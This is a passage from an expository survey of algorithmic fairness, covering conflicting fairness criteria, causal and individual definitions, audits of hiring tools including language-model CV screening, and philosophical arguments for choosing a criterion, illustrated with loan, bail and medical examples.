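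Ferrara proposes using different statistical tests for large and small groups, and reporting the smallest gap that could be detected at each group size. An audit cannot establish whether a smaller disparity exists. Reporting this limit shows how uncertain the results are, but an organisation still has to decide which groups to examine and what to do when a group is too small to test.

Missing data on group membership limits the five criteria. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of research on this problem, points out that it also affects definitions of fairness based on how a decision would change if a person belonged to another group.

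How to compare the groups is also a choice. The approval rates in the loan example fail the four-fifths rule, but the refusal rates were 64% and 77%, a ratio of 0.83, which would pass if the same test were applied to them. The difference between the groups is 13 percentage points for both approvals and refusals. An organisation that prefers ratios therefore has to decide whether to compare the rates at which people receive the benefit or the rates at which they don't.

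### Two assumptions about what the data mean

Even with accurate records and well-chosen groups, people can disagree about what a difference between groups means. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace much of the dispute over fairness criteria to this disagreement. They distinguish between the qualities an organisation would like to base a decision on and the data it has. For example, a college might want to admit students with perseverance but can only measure it indirectly, perhaps with a questionnaire.

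Since nobody can observe the qualities themselves, the college has to make an assumption about them. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

- "What you see is what you get": the data are accurate, so applicants who look similar on paper really are similar, and those who look different really are different.
- "We're all equal": the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so a large difference between them in the data must come from the way those qualities were measured.

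The two assumptions support different rules. If the data are accurate, the college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly, even if the groups then have different admission rates. If the groups are alike but the data misrepresent them, the college should admit both groups at similar rates.

Either rule can do harm if its assumption is false. When the groups really differ, equal admission rates mean that some members of the better-prepared group lose places to less-prepared members of the other. When the data are distorted, treating people according to their records carries the distortion into the decisions. In the 2021 version of their argument, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, Friedler and colleagues say that no single algorithm can be fair under both assumptions.

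Suppose applicants in group 1 average 60 on an admissions test and those in group 2 average 50. If the test is accurate, the groups' preparation differs by ten points. If the test understates group 2's preparation by ten points, the groups are equally prepared. The gap could also combine a real difference of five points with a distortion of five. Since the scores are the same in all three cases, collecting more of them would not show which explanation is correct.

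Other evidence can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students. A college could also check whether students with the same test score go on to get the same grades. But grades are also a measurement, and the college would have to assume they are accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with cost, so they could show that cost understated black patients' need. If black patients see doctors less often, some of their illnesses may go undiagnosed, so even that comparison may understate their need.

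*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers two groups that reoffend equally often, although police arrest one of them more. Few people would think it fair to give that group longer sentences. But the true reoffending rates usually cannot be measured, so anyone reasoning about them has to start from an assumption.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. Someone might accept that the groups differ in preparation but think the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school, and that the college should not count it against them. Friedler and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same whether the claim is factual or moral. Evidence about the test's accuracy could refute the factual claim but not the moral one.

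### Comparing individuals

Two families of definition try to avoid group averages altogether. One starts from the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. Dwork and colleagues express it as a limit on how differently a rule may treat any two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision for person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a choice between approval and refusal, D can be the difference between x's and y's chances of approval. The distance d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 70% chance of approval, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

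Some rule always meets this condition, because an organisation could give everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it. The calculation is well defined once someone has supplied d.

In the loan example, whether the bank is treating applicants fairly depends on d. The bank approves everyone who scores 60% and nobody who scores 20%, so the two groups' chances of approval differ by 1. If d is the difference between two scores, applicants from the two groups are only 0.4 apart, and the bank is treating them unfairly. If d is 2.5 times that difference, they are exactly 1 apart, and the bank meets the condition for every pair of applicants. The lending records give no reason to prefer one definition of d to the other.

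With more finely spaced scores, any yes-or-no threshold will separate two people who are almost identical. Friedler and colleagues prove this more generally. A lottery can avoid the problem if the chance of approval rises gradually with the score, which is why Dwork and colleagues let their decision rule M give probabilities. Some applicants would then be rejected while slightly less creditworthy ones are approved.

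Comparing individuals does not avoid the problem of distorted data either. If a test understates one group's preparation, equally prepared people from different groups will look different when the distance between them is based on test scores. Some researchers try to learn the distance from people's answers to questions about fairness, which leaves the judgement to the people who answer.

### Comparing a person with a counterfactual

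The other family asks what would have happened to the same person in a different group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to another group. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the condition as

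E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X].

X is what the organisation knows about a person, including their group. D is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 otherwise, and D(a′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group a′. Among people with the same X, the share who receive a favourable decision must equal the share who would have received one as members of group a′.

This differs from leaving race out of the model, because changing a person's race in the imagined world also changes whatever race affects. If race influences schooling and schooling influences test scores, the person would have had a different score. Working out that score requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which characteristics influence which others and by how much.

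Data cannot fully determine the causal model that counterfactual fairness depends on. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) explains that two causal models can fit all the observed data, and even the results of every possible experiment, yet imply different answers about which predictors are counterfactually fair. It replies to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), which argued that any algorithm that meets counterfactual fairness also meets demographic parity, and that one that meets demographic parity can be trivially modified to meet counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that for any predictor that meets demographic parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and under which the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

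It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race while they remain the same person. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers sometimes avoid this problem by changing only how a decision-maker perceives the person's race, for example by putting a different name on a job application. This makes an experiment possible but leaves out how race affected the person's life before they applied.

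Not everyone thinks that all effects of race on a decision are unfair. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a college that knows each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect the score in two ways: they change how well prepared a student is, and they give some students better coaching for the test. The college might consider the effect through preparation legitimate but not the effect through coaching. A more general criterion, path-specific fairness, allows for this:

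E[D(Π, A, a′) | W] = E[D | W].

Π is the set of causal paths that the college considers illegitimate, A is the applicant's actual group, and W is the information used to decide which applicants to compare. D(Π, A, a′) is the decision the applicant would have received if their group had changed to a′ only along the paths in Π. A causal model may help estimate how much of a gap comes through coaching, but someone still has to decide whether the path through coaching belongs in Π.

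### When causal criteria leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues also simulated a college applying these criteria to 100,000 applicants. They considered people who want the college to produce graduates and who place some value, possibly zero, on admitting more students from a disadvantaged group. For each causal criterion they tested, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group than the best policy that met the criterion.

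Under counterfactual fairness, and under path-specific fairness when only the coaching path was ruled out, the best permitted policy was a lottery. Suppose the college gives applicants in group 1 with top scores an 80% chance of admission, and gives nobody a higher chance. Had those applicants belonged to group 2, their scores would have varied, because schooling affects people differently. The criterion requires that their average chance of admission would still have been 80%. Since nobody's chance can exceed 80%, every score in group 2 must give a chance of exactly 80%. The same reasoning applied from group 2 to group 1 gives everyone in group 1 that chance too. The college must therefore ignore test scores and fill its places by lot.

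The argument assumes that a student with any score could have had any other score in the imagined world. If belonging to group 2 instead lowered each member's score by exactly ten points, the college could meet the criterion by lowering group 2's threshold by ten points. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. If the college also knew each applicant's age, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

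The broader result does not depend on the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants and outcomes, the main causal criteria lead to policies that everyone considered in the paper would reject in favour of some alternative. They prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is not unique to causal definitions. The efficient policies set a separate threshold for each group, as do those on the Pareto frontier between fairness and performance.

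"Everyone" here means people who judge a policy by how many students graduate and how many come from the disadvantaged group. It does not include an applicant who would be admitted only through the lottery, or someone who thinks it is wrong for unequal coaching to affect admissions, whatever the consequences. The theorem shows that following that person's principle leads to worse results by those two measures, which they might accept.

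### What the calculation leaves out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and Vertesi, 2019) argues that fairness also depends on things that, unlike the inputs discussed so far, do not appear in the calculation. It describes five "traps" that researchers fall into when they treat fairness as a property of a model, separate from the people and institutions around it.

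The framing trap is to assess only part of the system. Suppose a bail tool recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges detain all of those defendants, plus 10% of the people the tool would release in one group and 20% in the other. The tool satisfies demographic parity, but the final detention rates are 37% and 44%. In the health programme, however, the doctors' decisions hardly changed the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

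The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions may not hold. Computer scientists value code that works everywhere, but even two courts in the same country may have different concerns about fairness. The formalism trap is assuming that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, so the outcome alone does not show whether the treatment was fair. People also contest and revise what fairness means, and fixing a formula in software can end that debate without anyone's agreement.

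The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people who use it. A judge who sees a reoffending score at sentencing may give more weight to preventing future crime and less to rehabilitation, which the score does not measure. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be a technical tool, without asking whether to build one.

Selbst and colleagues accept the use of mathematical models, but want researchers to include at least one social element in them, such as how judges respond to scores, and to state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. They also argue that an organisation should study a system before introducing a tool into it, especially when mistakes could be serious.

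The health-care case supports both this criticism and a reply to it. A standard audit would have found the model's predictions calibrated, but the problem lay in what the developer had chosen to predict. Still, it took measurement to find the problem, show how large it was and check how much a new target reduced it. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly argue that enforcing the popular fairness criteria can harm the groups the criteria are meant to protect, and that careful work on targets and data is more useful. On this view, a gap between groups is a reason to investigate, and its cause determines what to do about it.

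### When a language model screens applicants

An employer can now give a language model a job description and a pile of CVs and ask whom to interview. This removes several things the usual fairness measures rely on. The employer has not trained the model to predict a particular outcome, so the target depends on how the model applies a phrase such as "strong candidate". The output may be a shortlist or a ranking without probabilities.

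The employer cannot test calibration without a score. To calculate precision or a true positive rate, it would first have to define success, for example as good performance after a year, and could then observe success only among the people it hired. To measure demographic parity, it needs only the shortlist and each applicant's group, but it may not know the groups because CVs often omit ethnicity.

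Experiments are easier with an algorithm than with a human recruiter, because the employer can submit the same CV many times under different names. A consistent difference in results would show that the name affects the decision. Like the job applications that Nilforoshan and colleagues mention, this tests only the effect of perceived group membership. It would not detect a preference for certain universities or unbroken careers that puts one group at a disadvantage.

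Ferrara (2026) offers a test for that kind of indirect effect in rankings whose inner workings are hidden. The auditor needs the applicants' characteristics, their groups and the final ranking. The method removes the part of the ranking explained by job-relevant characteristics, then tests whether the remainder is still related to group membership. It was not designed specifically for language models, but it does not require a target or access to the model. However, the auditor must decide which characteristics are relevant to the job. If an unbroken career counts as relevant, the test will not flag the disadvantage this creates for people who took time off to raise children.

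Equal shortlisting rates do not rule out unequal treatment either. Ferrara points out that a system can favour a group on one characteristic and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara calculates how much each characteristic contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently. With a free-text CV, the auditor would first have to decide what counts as a characteristic, since the same experience can appear as a job title, a sentence or a gap between two dates.

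## Arguments for preferring one fairness criterion to another

An organisation that cannot meet every fairness criterion has to choose among them. Data alone cannot settle the choice, so it requires a value judgement. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several arguments for particular criteria, and some justify the choice better than others. An argument can rest on a factual mistake, or it can suit a loan decision but not a medical test.

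### One threshold for everybody

Corbett-Davies and Goel think that an organisation should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and then apply the same threshold to everyone. They reason that people who pose similar risks should get similar treatment, whatever group they belong to. If a bank lends to one group at an 80% chance of repayment and to another only at 90%, it refuses people in the second group whom it would have accepted in the first, and so gives up profitable loans. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, because the bank acts as if it were paying to avoid certain customers.

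An organisation that applies a single threshold can still consider group membership when it estimates risk. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a score that leaves out sex overstates the risk women pose. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men.

Corbett-Davies and Goel distrust comparisons of error rates because these rates depend on people whose risk is far from the decision threshold. Suppose a court detains anyone with at least a 50% risk of reoffending. Of 200 defendants in one group, 100 have a 20% risk and 100 have a 60% risk. The court detains the riskier 100, of whom 40 would not have reoffended. Across the whole group, 120 people would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 40 out of 120, or 33%. Now suppose the police also arrest 100 people who pose no risk. The court releases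 them all, and the false positive rate falls to 40 out of 220, or 18%. The court now appears to treat the group more fairly, although it applies the same threshold as before and the police have arrested 100 harmless people.

The argument for one threshold assumes that the scores are accurate and that mistakes do equal harm in each group. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, describe cases where these assumptions fail. Suppose an employer's appraisals understate every woman's performance by five points, and the employer interviews anyone who scores 70. A woman whose true score is 72 is recorded at 67 and misses the interview that a man with the same true score would get. The single threshold therefore requires women to perform better than men to get an interview. Corbett-Davies and Goel would want to correct the scores first, but an employer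 that cannot do so might get closer to equal treatment with two thresholds.

The harm of a mistake can also differ between people. A job interview is arguably worth more to someone who is unemployed, and a refused loan does more damage to someone whom other lenders also refuse. Suppose a bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so it should lend when the chance of repayment is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If applicants in group 2 have nowhere else to borrow, a regulator might count an extra benefit of 1 for each loan they repay. The reasoning that led to a single threshold then leads to two, because the best threshold for group 2 falls to 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, while it stays at 80% for other applicants.

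Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold does not suit every case, since different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run and a diverse student body might benefit all students. They deny that equalising error rates would achieve either aim. Their position is therefore a strong default for decisions where the scores are good and the stakes are similar for everyone, but an organisation has to show that its own decision meets those conditions.

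### Hedden's coins

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that a perfectly fair predictor can violate every common fairness criterion except calibration within groups. In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%, regardless of which room the person is in.

Suppose there are 100 people in each room and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

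| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 60 with an 80% chance, 40 with a 5% chance | 50 with a 60% chance, 50 with a 40% chance |
| Coins that land heads | 50 | 50 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 96% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
| Precision | 80% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated, because coins with the same label land heads equally often in either room. Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all fail. The base rates are equal, so these criteria fail only because the coins in room 2 are harder to predict. Yet it is hard to say what anyone in room 2 could complain about, since the predictor uses the best possible information about each coin and treats every coin the same way. Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates, and that calibration is the only common criterion that bears on fairness.

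Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who argue that some kinds of prediction differ morally from others and so need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, but a bank's score for an applicant describes how other people with similar records behaved, and the applicant may object to being judged by their behaviour.

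A borrower's score also depends on what the bank has chosen to find out, whereas nobody can learn more about a coin than its true chance of landing heads. If a bank's scores for one group cluster around 50%, that may be because the bank never collected the information that would separate good borrowers from bad ones in that group. The bank would then be partly responsible for the unequal error rates. The earlier example of a bank that scores people by neighbourhood alone shows that checking calibration would not reveal this.

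The example also leaves out what happens after the prediction. A person loses nothing when someone wrongly predicts how their coin will land, but a defendant whom a court wrongly detains can lose a job or a home. Even if Hedden is right about predictions, showing that a decision based on a fair prediction is also fair requires a further argument.

Hedden's argument does show that the common inference from unequal error rates to unfairness is invalid, even when base rates are equal. Unequal error rates could still be evidence of unfairness, just as a fever is evidence of infection without proving it.

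### Unequal errors as evidence

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates as evidence of this kind. As Raghavan (2024) explains in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Hellman argues that calibration is about beliefs, while fairness is about actions. If a score is calibrated, a judge who reads that a defendant has a 30% risk can believe it, whatever the defendant's race, but the score does not determine whether the judge should detain someone at 30%.

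Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which indicates how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. If the ratio differs between groups, the decision-maker may be weighing the mistakes differently for each group. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly labelled about 1.5 black defendants as higher risk for each black reoffender it missed, compared with about 0.76 for white defendants. That looks like a greater willingness to make mistakes that harm black defendants.

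However, the ratio between the two kinds of error can also differ between groups when the priorities are the same. In the original loan example, the bank used one threshold and had equal error rates, but it made 0.6 wrong approvals for each wrong refusal in group 1 and 1.6 in group 2, because the groups had different base rates. In Hedden's rooms, where base rates are equal, the ratios are 6 and 1. An auditor who finds different ratios has reason to ask how the organisation set its threshold and what information it had, but the difference alone does not establish discrimination.

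In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) questions whether equal false positive rates capture anything important about fairness. According to Raghavan, Long concludes that procedural fairness requires calibration and that differences in error rates are irrelevant to it. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision-maker reaches a decision, such as whether it judges everyone by the same appropriate standard. A court can treat all defendants with a 60% risk the same way, and their groups' false positive rates can still differ because those rates depend on how many other members have high or low risks. The other members' risks have no effect on how the court handled any one defendant's case.

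Unequal errors can still do harm, and a fair procedure can distribute that harm unjustly. Weerts and colleagues cite Long for the view that it matters what a misclassified person suffers and what moral claim they have to avoid it. They also read Long as giving a reason why failing to meet equalised odds in pretrial decisions can be morally wrong. Nathan Srebro, who helped introduce equalised odds, described the disadvantaged group as "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm (quoted by Raghavan). A black defendant in Broward County who would not have reoffended can object to bearing more of that burden, even if nobody applied a different standard to black defendants.

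Hellman and Long therefore disagree less than they seem to. Long argues against using error rates as evidence that a tool is biased, but that argument does little to justify a policy that jails people as a result of those errors.

### What the decision gives or takes away

The same kind of wrong prediction can help a person in one setting and harm them in another. Weerts and colleagues compare selecting people for job interviews with selecting patients for a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Every qualified applicant benefits from an interview, so it can make sense to compare the rates at which groups get one. The treatment benefits only people who would otherwise develop the disease.

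Suppose that people in one group are more likely to get the disease because they live in areas without affordable, nutritious food. Demographic parity would require doctors to treat the same share of each group, so fewer people in the disadvantaged group would get the treatment they need. Someone who rightly sees the group's higher rate of disease as unjust might still choose demographic parity to correct for it, if they did not consider how the treatment decision affects people.

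Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, uses John Rawls's philosophy to connect the choice of criterion to these effects. Rawls accepted social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off members of society. The second condition is known as the difference principle.

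Buijsman applies fair equality of opportunity to jobs and education, where he favours demographic parity, adjusted if necessary for legitimate differences between applicants. He applies the difference principle to most other goods. An organisation should find out which mistake most affects people's welfare, choose a criterion that concerns that mistake, and accept a loss of accuracy only if it leaves the worst-off better off. For loans, he thinks the most harmful mistake is lending to people who will default. In diagnosis, it is usually missing an illness, as long as doctors confirm a positive result before starting treatment.

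Zou and Khern-am-nuai's study of mortgage applications, which Buijsman discusses, shows how the approach works. A model with a fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between black applicants and others from 17.4% to 1.46%. The number of black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820. Total lending to black applicants therefore rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the overall false positive rate more than quadrupled. Buijsman thinks it plausible that the extra debt left black applicants worse off as a group, in which case Rawls's principle would favour the model without the constraint. Confirming this would require records of who repaid, which mortgage application data usually lack.

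In the loan example, 190 people in group 2 have a score of 60%. If the bank lends to them, 114 will repay and 76 will default. The group gains overall only if a default harms a borrower less than 1.5 times as much as a repaid loan benefits one. A bank could estimate the actual ratio of harm to benefit from what happens to its borrowers' finances, so Rawls's principle turns part of a moral dispute into an empirical question. The bank would still have to decide how to weigh a bankruptcy against several families' new homes.

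The argument has gaps. Buijsman admits that organisations often do not know how well off people are or how a model will affect them in the long run. Rawls meant his principles for society as a whole, so Buijsman has to argue that companies share responsibility for meeting them. The difference principle also gives little direct support to any criterion that requires equal rates. A bank could equalise false positive rates by lending to more people in group 1 who will default, which would do nothing for group 2. Someone who takes the difference principle seriously should measure the welfare of the worst-off directly and use error rates only as a rough guide.

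Joachim Baumann and Christoph Heitz propose a method that does not depend on one theory of justice. The organisation states whom it is comparing, what benefit or harm the decision brings them, and which pattern of justice the result should follow, such as equality between groups or the best possible result for the worse-off group. The table applies the method to a loan and to an inspection that can end in punishment, such as DUO's checks on student grants.

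| | Loan | Punitive inspection |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | Applicants who would repay | People who followed the rules |
| Benefit or harm | Getting the loan | Being investigated |
| Criterion if the pattern is equality | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
| Aim if the pattern favours the worse-off group | Raise the lower true positive rate | Reduce the higher false positive rate |

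Other answers lead to other criteria. If being investigated is a burden even for people who broke the rules, the agency should compare everyone who receives the grant, and the right criterion is demographic parity. If the main complaint is that inspectors need less evidence to investigate one group, the right criterion is predictive parity, which requires that equal shares of the people investigated in each group had broken the rules. A paper in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020) similarly argues that the right criterion depends on the roles of decisions and actual outcomes. Either can be the benefit that people receive, or the fact that justifies giving some people more than others.

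The method shows where two people disagree, but not who is right. The hardest part is deciding which differences justify unequal treatment. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) considers the popular proposal that only differences in effort should count, not differences in circumstances. People do not fully control their income or education, but a lender cannot sensibly ignore either. Someone's ability to repay may reflect their parents' wealth, their own talents and habits, and discrimination by employers, and no data set separates these influences cleanly.

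### When equal rates help nobody

Some ways of meeting a criterion make one group worse off without making anyone better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit made it a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In the loan example, the bank's cheapest way to achieve equal opportunity was to level down by refusing 200 good prospects in group 1.

Medical tests provide a starker example. Suppose a test has the same error rates as the predictor in Hedden's example, and no better test is available for group 2. In each group, 50 of the 100 patients have a disease. The test finds 48 of the sick patients in group 1 but only 30 in group 2. It also leads doctors to treat 12 healthy patients in group 1 and 20 in group 2.

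A clinic can still achieve equalised odds by choosing some patients at random, as the method of Hardt and colleagues allows. In group 1, it could treat 61% of the patients who test positive and a third of those who test negative. Its decisions would then be as unreliable for group 1 as they are for group 2. Doctors would miss 18 more sick patients and treat 8 more healthy ones, and nothing would change for anyone in group 2.

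Weerts and colleagues explain why no choice of thresholds can avoid this. Thresholds and lotteries determine how an organisation uses its scores, but cannot make those scores more informative. Another problem with lotteries is that two patients with identical results can receive different treatment, and the clinic can give neither a reason.

The objection is weaker when places are scarce. If an employer has 50 interviews to offer, an interview that a qualified applicant in one group loses can go to a qualified applicant in the other. Weerts and colleagues think this transfer might be justified if the second group has suffered historical injustice. That argument does not apply to the clinic, which has no shortage of treatment.

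Hardt and colleagues' point about incentives partly supports equal error rates, since an organisation that must match its worst performance for every group has a reason to improve it. But until a better test exists, equalising the rates would harm the health of the clinic's patients in group 1. The clinic would do better to treat the gap in error rates as a warning and look for a test that works for group 2. Weerts and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Unequal error rates can help a clinic discover that its test serves some patients badly, but a clinic that aims for equal rates can achieve them without helping those patients.

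### Deciding by a fair procedure

Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that choosing a criterion is primarily a political task and only secondarily a technical one. Each criterion reflects the position of some people more than others, so any choice among them favours somebody's interests. In a democracy, people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through representatives. A data scientist who picks a criterion alone denies them that say, even if the reasons for the choice are good.

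Wong adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care, where no budget can cover every treatment and people disagree about priorities. The procedure's four conditions would require the following of a bank.

- Publicity: the bank publishes its criterion and its reasons, and explains in plain language who gains and who loses.
- Relevance: its reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could accept.
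- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the choice, and the bank reconsiders it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Regulation: a public body makes sure that the bank meets the other three conditions.

Critics of Daniels and Sabin object that the two never make clear who counts as a person looking for fair terms. Wong therefore considers a stricter version of the relevance condition, under which the bank should choose the option that is most acceptable to those who find it least acceptable. The bank could not then override the complaints of the most vulnerable with a general appeal to efficiency. A simple vote would not be enough either, because voters do not have to give reasons or respond to other people's reasons.

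This procedure is better at excluding bad reasons than at choosing between good ones. Wong acknowledges that the stricter condition gives no standard for weighing competing claims. A defendant who would be wrongly jailed and a person who would otherwise become the victim of a crime both have serious complaints, and it is unclear whose should count as stronger. Deliberation can also favour people who are used to arguing in public, and the choice of whom to invite is itself disputed.

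Wong assumes that reasonable people disagree and that at least some of the options are equally justifiable, but he explicitly denies that every choice can be justified. Arguments can rule out some options before anyone deliberates. For example, the clinic should not randomise its patients' treatment to equalise error rates, and it should not treat the same share of two groups when the disease is more common in one. A supporter of a single threshold, a follower of Rawls and a doctor could all agree on both points.

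People would agree less about fairness in bail decisions than in medicine. Patients and doctors mostly want the same thing, an accurate diagnosis, so few people would defend a rule that makes diagnosis worse. In bail decisions, a lower threshold for detention protects some people by jailing others. Better arguments can expose mistakes on each side, but they cannot remove this conflict of interests. Procedures matter most for such decisions, where several options remain defensible and each harms different people.

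### Changing the decision instead of the criterion

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that all these arguments rest on the assumption that a court will detain people it considers dangerous, and address only how it should choose them. Green considers what would happen if the predictions were perfect. A perfect tool would identify exactly the people who went on to reoffend, so it would satisfy calibration, predictive parity and equalised odds. In Broward County, where black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, a court that followed it would still jail a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants.

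Green considers this unjust because past and present discrimination helped produce the difference in reoffending. Black communities would suffer once from the conditions that lead to crime and again from detention. The objection applies to both a single threshold and equal error rates, since a perfect predictor satisfies both.

Green recommends two kinds of reform. One reduces the disparities that exist before the decision, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduced crime in studies that Green cites. The other reduces the harm that follows from a high score. A court could offer a high-risk defendant support instead of detention, or stop detaining people for minor offences. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and have not observed an increase in reoffending. These results are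 encouraging, but comparing reoffending before and after a reform cannot rule out other causes.

Green also cites research finding that detention prevents crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on future crime. If that holds generally, much of the apparent conflict between fairness and public safety comes from counting only the immediate benefit of detention, as the Broward County estimates did.

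The impossibility theorems still apply, as Raghavan points out, because an agency that offers support still has to predict who needs it. People may mind less when the mistake is an unnecessary offer of help. The dispute can return when help is scarce, as in the earlier example of free rides to court. Green's reforms also don't settle what a judge should do today with a defendant whom the law allows the court to detain.

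The reforms also need someone able and willing to carry them out. A legislature can change bail law or fund housing, but Raghavan doubts that a private company has the expertise to analyse social inequality or much incentive to pay for that analysis. A bank can more easily offer smaller loans, or advise rejected applicants on how to qualify, than change the differences in family wealth among its applicants.

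*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) goes further than Green in rejecting fairness as a property of algorithms. Narayanan, who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, now argues that researchers should study the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including its staff, its rules and the people it serves. He still regards fairness metrics as useful for detecting discrimination, but says organisations should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

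One of his reasons is that the same algorithm can have different effects depending on who uses it. When Kentucky introduced a risk tool for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. The tool was no more biased than the judges, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Within the same county, black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An audit of the scores alone would not have detected this difference in how judges responded to the tool.

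His other reason is that comparing groups cannot reveal harms that everyone suffers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls complaints about such harms non-comparative, and includes them in its survey whether or not they are strictly about fairness. Even if COMPAS had equal error rates for every race, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed.

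Similarly, a hiring tool that picked applicants at random could pass an audit for demographic parity. When reporters digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video interview, one tool gave the applicant a much higher score. Narayanan says that companies advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. An applicant rejected by a tool that does not predict job performance has a complaint that comparisons between groups will not capture.

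Narayanan's criticism is convincing about what audits leave out, but organisations still have to choose a criterion. Measuring a gap can lead to improvement, as it did with the health-care model, and Narayanan accepts that public pressure over measured disparities has made some companies change or withdraw their systems. Even an organisation that studies its whole process has to judge which of the disparities it finds are acceptable.

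Narayanan wants more public argument and fewer philosophical proofs in making that judgement. His example is Amazon, which in 2016 used data on cost and efficiency to choose where to offer free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in the areas it chose. Researchers could write a fairness definition to support almost any position on how far Amazon should correct this disparity. Narayanan expects fierce resistance to a position the public rejects, however well argued it is.

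He also doubts that people can state their values in advance. He draws on a 1959 article by Charles Lindblom, a scholar of public administration, who observed that officials usually compare specific policies and discover from their choices how much of one goal they would give up for another, rather than agreeing on a ranking of goals first. On this account, a bank's directors would struggle to say how much profit they would give up for a smaller gap in approval rates. They could more easily say whether they prefer a rule that earns 160 and approves 40 people in group 2 to one that earns 10 and approves 190.

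## Learning a fairness criterion from people's judgements

Some researchers have built a method on an idea like Lindblom's. They show people pairs of decision rules, record which rule each person prefers, and calculate the priorities that best explain the choices. An organisation can then look for the rule that best satisfies those priorities. This is the most ambitious technical approach to choosing a criterion, because it treats people's values as data.

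### Working out weights from choices

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced the method, called metric elicitation. In its simplest form, it assumes that a person rates a rule by

a × (share of true negatives) + (1 − a) × (share of true positives),

where a is between 0 and 1. The rule with the highest rating selects everyone whose probability of being a positive is at least a, so finding a person's weights amounts to finding their preferred threshold. A program starts with the whole range from 0 to 1, asks the person to compare the results of a few thresholds, drops the half of the range that the answers rule out, and repeats.

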